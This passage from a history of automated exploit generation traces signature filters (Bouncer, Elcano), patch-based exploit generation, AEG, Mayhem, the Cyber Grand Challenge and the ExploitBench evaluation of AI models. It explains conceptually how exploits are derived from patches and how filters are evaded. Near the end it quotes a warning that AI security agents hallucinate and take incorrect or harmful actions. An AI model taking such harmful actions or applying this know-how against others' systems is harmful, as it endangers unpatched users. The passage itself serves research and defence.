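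Summaries keep library code from making the formula too large, but someone must write them or build a tool that generates them. A wrong summary can also make the signature wrong. For example, if a summary lists a function's copy limit as 100 bytes when the real limit is 200, the filter can miss an overflow.

Costa and colleagues called the 2007 technique "promising" but objected that its formulas were large even if the tool unrolled each loop only once, which they blamed on its treatment of memory. When an address depends on the input, a later read might return the value from any of several earlier writes, and the formula has to cover them all. Their own tool, Bouncer, uses the actual addresses from a recorded attack. This makes the conditions simpler, but Bouncer generally requires any address that depends on the input to match the recording, so an attack that makes the program use another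 address can get past the filter.

### Bouncer's search for more attacks

Bouncer also tries to cover many paths, but does so by generating new attacks. It starts with the conditions along the path of one captured attack. In Costa and colleagues' example, a program formats part of a message into a 1,024-byte buffer if the message's third byte is 1. The captured attack has 1,500 non-zero bytes after that byte. The first filter requires exactly 1,500 non-zero bytes there, and it also requires the first two bytes to be positive because the program tested them on that path.

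To loosen the filter, Bouncer replaces the conditions from inside the library's formatting function with a summary, which requires at least 1,013 non-zero bytes. It then works backwards through the recording and drops the conditions on the first two bytes, since they don't affect the overflow. To find other paths, it removes or duplicates bytes in the attack and runs the program on the result. If the altered message is still an exploit, Bouncer builds a filter for it too and combines it with the others. The team had first tried a systematic search, reversing one condition at a time and using a solver to find a matching input, but it took too long.

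Unlike Brumley's team, Costa and colleagues worked out by hand which messages could exploit each of their four test programs, then compared the filters with the results. The filters for Microsoft SQL Server and stunnel, a program that encrypts network connections, caught every exploit, but those for two web servers, GHttpd and Null HTTPd, missed some. For example, an attacker could get past the GHttpd filter by putting spaces before the word GET.

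The search took 4.7 hours for SQL Server and 16.2 hours for stunnel, and it reached the 24-hour limit before finishing for either web server. A defender could install the first, narrower filter after tens of seconds. On the two servers whose speed Costa and colleagues measured, the finished filters reduced throughput by less than 1%.

### Elcano's search through message fields

Caballero and colleagues objected that Bouncer still worked on individual bytes, so attackers could evade its filters by changing the length or order of fields. Their tool, Elcano, first discarded the parsing conditions, as described earlier for ATPhttpd. It then reversed the remaining conditions one at a time and used a solver to generate a message for each unexplored branch, which Bouncer's developers had given up on doing.

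Elcano also merges paths that come back together. It treats two branches as the same if the program has reached the same instruction through the same sequence of function calls, with the same condition to test and the same values in memory. In one of the paper's examples, a web server accepts GET or HEAD, checks whether the address begins with "/cgi-bin/", and continues to the flaw whatever the result. Listing the four paths separately takes 14 conditions. The weakest precondition that Elcano calculates over the merged graph has only four, none of them for the "/cgi-bin/" check.

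Elcano explored every branch it found in four of six test programs. It took 55 seconds for GHttpd, compared with more than 24 hours for Bouncer, and 23 minutes for SQL Server, compared with Bouncer's 4.7 hours. The comparison favors Elcano somewhat, because it started with a description of the message format and relied on a separate tool for the vulnerability condition. In the Windows code that reads WMF image files, Elcano found that files with either of two version numbers can reach the flaw. A filter that matched only files with the captured file's version number would miss an attack that used the other.

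Caballero and colleagues write that Bouncer's signature for SQL Server covers only a fraction of the paths to the flaw, whereas Costa and colleagues found no exploit that it missed. The two teams also give different conditions for an overflow. Costa and colleagues say it takes more than 60 non-zero bytes after the first byte, while Caballero and colleagues say the database name must be longer than 64 bytes. If both teams meant the same overflow, either Bouncer's filter blocks some harmless messages or Elcano's misses some short attacks.

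Elcano reached its six-hour limit on the other two programs before it had explored every branch. One was the Windows service that lets programs call each other across a network, and the unfinished formula for it already contained 1,651 conditions.

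## From filters to automatic discovery of exploitable bugs

A filter and an attack generator can use the same formula. The filter checks whether an incoming message makes the formula true, while the generator uses a solver to look for a message that does. In the 2007 array example, a filter that receives 31 computes a remainder of 15 and blocks the input. Given only the condition, a solver might return 15 or −31.

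The 2006 tool already used a solver in this way to collect exploits for its regular expressions, and the 2006 paper proposed doing the same to confirm that a bug is exploitable. But searching is much harder than checking, and a solver may run out of time or memory before it finds an answer.

### What a patch gives away

Users of the signature tools had to specify where the flaw was and what made execution unsafe. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008) derived both from the vendor's patch. Vendors often fix a flaw by adding a missing check on the input. The position of the new check marks the vulnerability point, and an input that fails the check probably meets the vulnerability condition. An attacker can therefore calculate the weakest precondition for failing the check and use a solver to find an input that works against computers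 still running the old version.

Their toy example is a program that reads a number and uses it to calculate how much memory to reserve:

```
if input is even:  s = input + 2
else:              s = input + 3
(patched version only: if s <= input, stop with an error)
resize the memory area to s bytes
```

The numbers have 32 bits, so the largest is 4,294,967,295, and adding 1 to it gives 0. If the input is 4,294,967,294, *s* becomes 0. The old program reserves no memory and then tries to use it. The patched program notices that *s* is not larger than the input and stops. Working backwards from a failed check gives

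(*input* is even ⇒ *input* + 2 ≤ *input*) ∧ (*input* is odd ⇒ *input* + 3 ≤ *input*)

No number satisfies this condition in ordinary arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic only the three largest numbers do. Random testing would hit one of them about once in 1.4 billion tries.

For a real patch, an existing comparison tool first lists the differences between the two binaries. Brumley's team then builds and solves a formula for each new check. Each solution is only a candidate exploit, because some differences don't change what the program does. If a compiler has turned *i* > 10 into *i* − 1 > 9, for example, the tool may report a new check. The team therefore runs each candidate on the old program under a monitor that detects unsafe behaviour. The method doesn't cover patches that only enlarge the buffer, because they add no check.

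### One path, all paths, or some of each

The 2008 team tried three ways of building the formula. The first records the program handling a normal input and uses only that path, much like the 2006 single-path method. The second takes every path in the chop, as in 2007, with each loop unrolled once. The third, which was new, follows a recorded path part of the way and then covers all the paths from there to the new check.

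Using the single recorded path produced exploits for three of the five Microsoft programs tested. For the other two, no input that followed the path could fail the check. Covering every path worked for two programs. It failed for two others because the solver ran out of memory, and for the last because the formula generator could not handle some system calls. The mixed method worked for four programs, including the two for which both other methods had failed.

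In one of those two programs, the route to the flaw passed through five functions. The team varied the mixture by covering all the paths through the last one, two or three functions and using the recording for the rest.

| Functions covered in full | Paths | Formula size (expressions) | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 496 | 309,250 | 19 seconds |
| 2 | 496 | 310,414 | 23 seconds |
| 3 | 10,416 | 6,549,513 | Out of memory |

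The formula for three functions needs only about 630 expressions per path, so the 2007 calculation was keeping it compact, but the solver still could not handle the total number of expressions.

### Minutes against a day

Brumley and colleagues generated an exploit for each of the five programs. Their fastest methods took between 28 seconds and a little over six minutes, including the time to compare the old and new versions. These times cover only the check that mattered, because the team assumed that an attacker could examine all the reported differences in parallel on many compromised computers. An attacker with one computer would not have needed much longer if they had started with the functions that the patch changed least, because the right check would have come first for four programs and third for the other.

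The team compared these times with a study of Windows Update by Gkantsidis and colleagues, in which about 24 hours passed before 80% of the observed internet addresses had checked for a new patch. Worms such as Slammer had infected most vulnerable computers within minutes. The team concluded that the first people to receive a patch could attack most of the others before they had a chance to download it.

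The delay was real, but the comparison with Slammer does not fit all five flaws. Slammer needed no action from its victims, whereas two of the flaws were in code that displays images, so an attacker would usually have to get someone to open an image.

In April 2008, the security news site CGISecurity posted an abstract of the paper that concluded that Windows Update, as it then worked, "can detract from overall security" (CGISecurity, 2008). Another version of the paper omits that sentence from the abstract but still calls for a redesign of patch distribution. The team proposed disguising the changes in a patch, speeding up delivery by letting computers pass patches to one another, or sending encrypted patches and releasing the short key once most computers had a copy. Encryption would let everyone unlock the patch at the same time, but users would have to wait for a fix already on their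 computers, and a computer that was offline when the key came out would still be exposed.

### The dispute over "exploit"

In *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), the company Errata Security called the paper "a bit overstated" because what it called exploits were not working exploits. Errata divided the job into five steps: compare the versions, find values that make the changed function fail, build a message or file that delivers those values, turn the failure into control of the machine, and adapt the attack to different versions of the target. In Errata's view, the paper's method automated only the second step, which was usually the quickest.

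Brumley and colleagues use the same broad definition of an exploit as in the signature papers. It does not assume a particular goal for the attacker, so a crash is enough. All five results meet that definition, although the team had to confirm two by hand because they had no monitor for that kind of unsafe behaviour. They state that the method covers only flaws fixed by new input checks and may not work in every case.

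Errata's description of the automation is a little too narrow. When the tool started from a recording of a program handling a real request or file, the solution described a new request or file, which completes much of the third step. But when the tool analysed a library function by itself, the solution was only a set of arguments for that function, and an attacker would still have to find a way to deliver them.

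Errata was largely right about the fourth step. The team did gain control through three of the five flaws, but only by repeating the attack until the program's memory happened to have the expected layout. In his lecture slides *Symbolic Execution and Automated Exploit Generation*, Brumley (2011) acknowledged that the earlier work had automatically generated only inputs that violated the new checks, "not control flow hijacks".

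In a blog post also titled *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, another security specialist, Gunter Ollmann (2008), agreed that the method was technically feasible but thought it unlikely to change the threat much. He argued that criminals already paid the most for exploits that appeared within hours of a patch, and that skilled people could produce them fast enough. Errata likewise expected somebody to have a working exploit within 24 hours of a major patch. Both critics took this danger for granted and questioned how much automation would add to it.

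### Adding control to the definition

Brumley's group at Carnegie Mellon then set out to find bugs without a patch and to show that an attacker could take control through them. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, in *AEG* (2011), define an exploit as an input ε that satisfies

Π<sub>bug</sub>(ε) ∧ Π<sub>exploit</sub>(ε) = true

The first condition requires the input to drive the program into an unsafe state, which was the only requirement in the 2008 definition. The second requires the program to then run what the attacker wants. In the HELLO example, the 200-byte attack meets both conditions. The 16-letter name meets the first but probably not the second, since one misplaced zero byte is unlikely to give the attacker control.

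A filter should use only the first condition, because a defender wants to block crashes too. The stronger definition helps a developer with thousands of reported bugs decide which to fix first.

Whether a bug is exploitable depends on details that source code doesn't show. If a program copies 12 bytes into a 10-byte buffer, the C code is wrong, but the compiler may have reserved 16 bytes, in which case the copy does no damage. The 2011 system therefore looks for bugs in the source code, where the search is easier, then runs the binary to learn its memory layout. It adds the conditions for taking control to those for reaching the bug, gives the combined formula to a solver, and tests the resulting input on the program.

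### Why the search went forward again

The group returned to forward symbolic execution to find the bugs. A weakest-precondition calculation needs a known starting point, and there is none without a patch or a captured attack. In the 2011 slides, Brumley praised weakest preconditions for their small formulas but noted that working backwards makes it harder to fill in actual values, such as configuration settings and the results of system calls.

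Forward execution is also difficult because most paths lead to no bug. A loop that copies text until it reaches a zero byte creates a new path for every possible length, and an ordinary tool may spend hours on strings too short to overflow anything. In "preconditioned symbolic execution", Avgerinos and colleagues first estimate how long an input must be to cause an overflow, then skip every path that requires a shorter one. The precondition need not be the weakest one. If it is stricter than the conditions for an exploit, the search may miss some exploits.

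The group generated 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs, averaging just under two minutes each. Two of the flaws were previously unknown. KLEE, the symbolic execution tool they built their system on, found only one of the exploitable bugs by itself. The system produced ten of the exploits without hints from the user, but for the other six someone had to supply part of the input, such as the "@" in an email address. The group had chosen the programs from public lists of known vulnerabilities, so the results don't measure the system's success rate on ordinary software. They also did not consider two common defences, one that randomises where data sits in memory and one that stops programs from running code in areas meant for data.

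Avgerinos and colleagues also generated multiple exploits by finding different solutions to the same formula, and got 3,265 for one program in an hour. They suggested feeding such exploits to a signature generator. Brumley suggested the same in another set of 2011 slides, *Automatically Identifying Exploitable Bugs*. A defender could then build a filter like those of 2006 without waiting for an attack.

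### BitBlaze, BAP and Mayhem

The tools changed more gradually than the goals. The 2008 work used BitBlaze, a set of programs for analysing binaries that Dawn Song's group developed at the University of California, Berkeley. Song's paper *BitBlaze* lists Brumley among the team. Its Vine component translates machine code into an intermediate representation and calculates chops and weakest preconditions. The TEMU component records what a program does as it runs, and Rudder looks for inputs that take a program down new paths.

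Brumley's group at Carnegie Mellon later built the Binary Analysis Platform (BAP). Brumley, Jager and colleagues write in *BAP* that it draws on lessons from earlier platforms. The platform writes out every side effect of an instruction, as the 2006 translator did, and the group used it to solve formulas hundreds of megabytes in size.

Translation remained laborious. In *Automatic Exploit Generation*, a 2014 review of their research, Brumley's group recalled spending almost a year finding errors in their description of the x86 instructions that shift bits left or right. They also said they had been naive to treat the solver as a black box in 2006, since a small change to a formula could determine whether the solver finished.

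Mayhem used BAP as its translator and no longer needed source code. In *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues (2012) used Mayhem to demonstrate 29 exploitable vulnerabilities in Linux and Windows programs, two of them previously undocumented. Mayhem runs a program normally until the attacker's input affects a jump, then switches to symbolic execution. At each branch that could go either way depending on the input, it starts a separate copy of the analysis. When the copies fill memory, it saves some and resumes them later.

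Mayhem also had to handle addresses that depend on the input, which Bouncer had usually fixed at their recorded values. Cha and colleagues found that they would have missed 40% of their exploits with this shortcut, so Mayhem keeps several possible addresses in the formula where it can.

For the 2014 review, the group tested Mayhem on the 1,168 programs in one directory of Debian, a version of Linux. They fed the programs unusual inputs for 13 minutes and traced the resulting 756 crashes to 52 distinct bugs. They found by hand that an attacker could take control through five of the bugs. Mayhem generated exploits for four, each in under half a minute. It failed on the fifth because a single unnecessary condition overwhelmed the solver, but succeeded in less than five seconds after the group removed that condition.

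The group described Mayhem as "sound but incomplete", the combination that Brumley had chosen for filters in 2006. Every bug it reports comes with a working exploit, but it misses some exploitable bugs. The group considered the general problem "far from being solved", since flaws deep inside large programs such as web browsers were still out of reach.

*Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* (Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues, 2014) returned to the idea of covering many paths with one formula. It combined a forward search with static symbolic execution, which can describe a stretch of branching code without following each path separately. A later magazine article with the same title explains that the search switches between the two. This resembles the mixed method of 2008, but it explores a program without a patch to identify a target. The group found twice as many bugs as with earlier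 forward methods and was running the system daily on 33,248 Linux programs.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge and AI

Brumley and Thanassis Avgerinos founded ForAllSecure in 2012 to develop Mayhem. Its main test was the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, between autonomous systems. An engineer who joined the company recalls in ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* that the team spent thousands of hours over two years extending Mayhem, particularly its symbolic execution. Mayhem won the 2016 contest and its $2 million prize.

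By then symbolic execution was only part of such a system. The *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017) covers Mayhem and another winning entry, Mechanical Phish, and also discusses fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on many altered inputs. DARPA's purpose was also broader than attack, since it wanted machines that could find, confirm and repair flaws.

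Sean Heelan, who has worked on exploit generation since a master's thesis in 2009, observed in *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters* that systems from before 2016 mostly made self-contained exploits for simple overflows. Heelan considered their architecture unlikely to work for more complex bugs or against modern defences, and used ideas from fuzzing instead.

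Bugcrowd, a company that organises security testing by outside researchers, bought Brumley's company, by then named Mayhem Security, in November 2025. Brumley is now Bugcrowd's chief AI and science officer and a professor at Carnegie Mellon, according to AI Engineer's speaker profile *David Brumley* (2026). In SecurityInfoWatch's *Bugcrowd Acquires Mayhem Security to Launch AI-Powered, Human-in-the-Loop Cybersecurity Platform*, Brumley described the company's work of "over a decade", a period that goes back to Mayhem but not to the signature papers, as technology that "thinks and learns like an attacker".

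In *AI Runs Fast But Humans Steer*, an interview with Pandagle, Brumley also warned that AI agents in security work hallucinate and will take incorrect or harmful actions. Brumley's current research relies on the same remedy the 2008 team used for their candidates, running the result to see what the program does.

Brumley and Seunghyun Lee created ExploitBench, which tests how far an AI system can get in developing an exploit for a known flaw. It uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and checks for 16 capabilities. Triggering a crash counts for less than reading or writing arbitrary memory, escaping the browser's protections, or running code of the attacker's choice. ExploitBench judges each result by the program's behaviour, so a model gets no credit for falsely claiming success. In May 2026 Bugcrowd published a report by Brumley on measuring AI models against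 this "exploitation ladder".

An AI system tested on ExploitBench doesn't have to discover the flaw, so it is in much the same position as an attacker who has just studied a patch. The higher rungs correspond to the work that Errata said the 2008 tool left to people. A model that reached them would shorten the hardest part of the job, so defenders would have less time to install the patch. The number of computers an attacker could then reach would still depend on how quickly their owners updated them, which ExploitBench does not measure.
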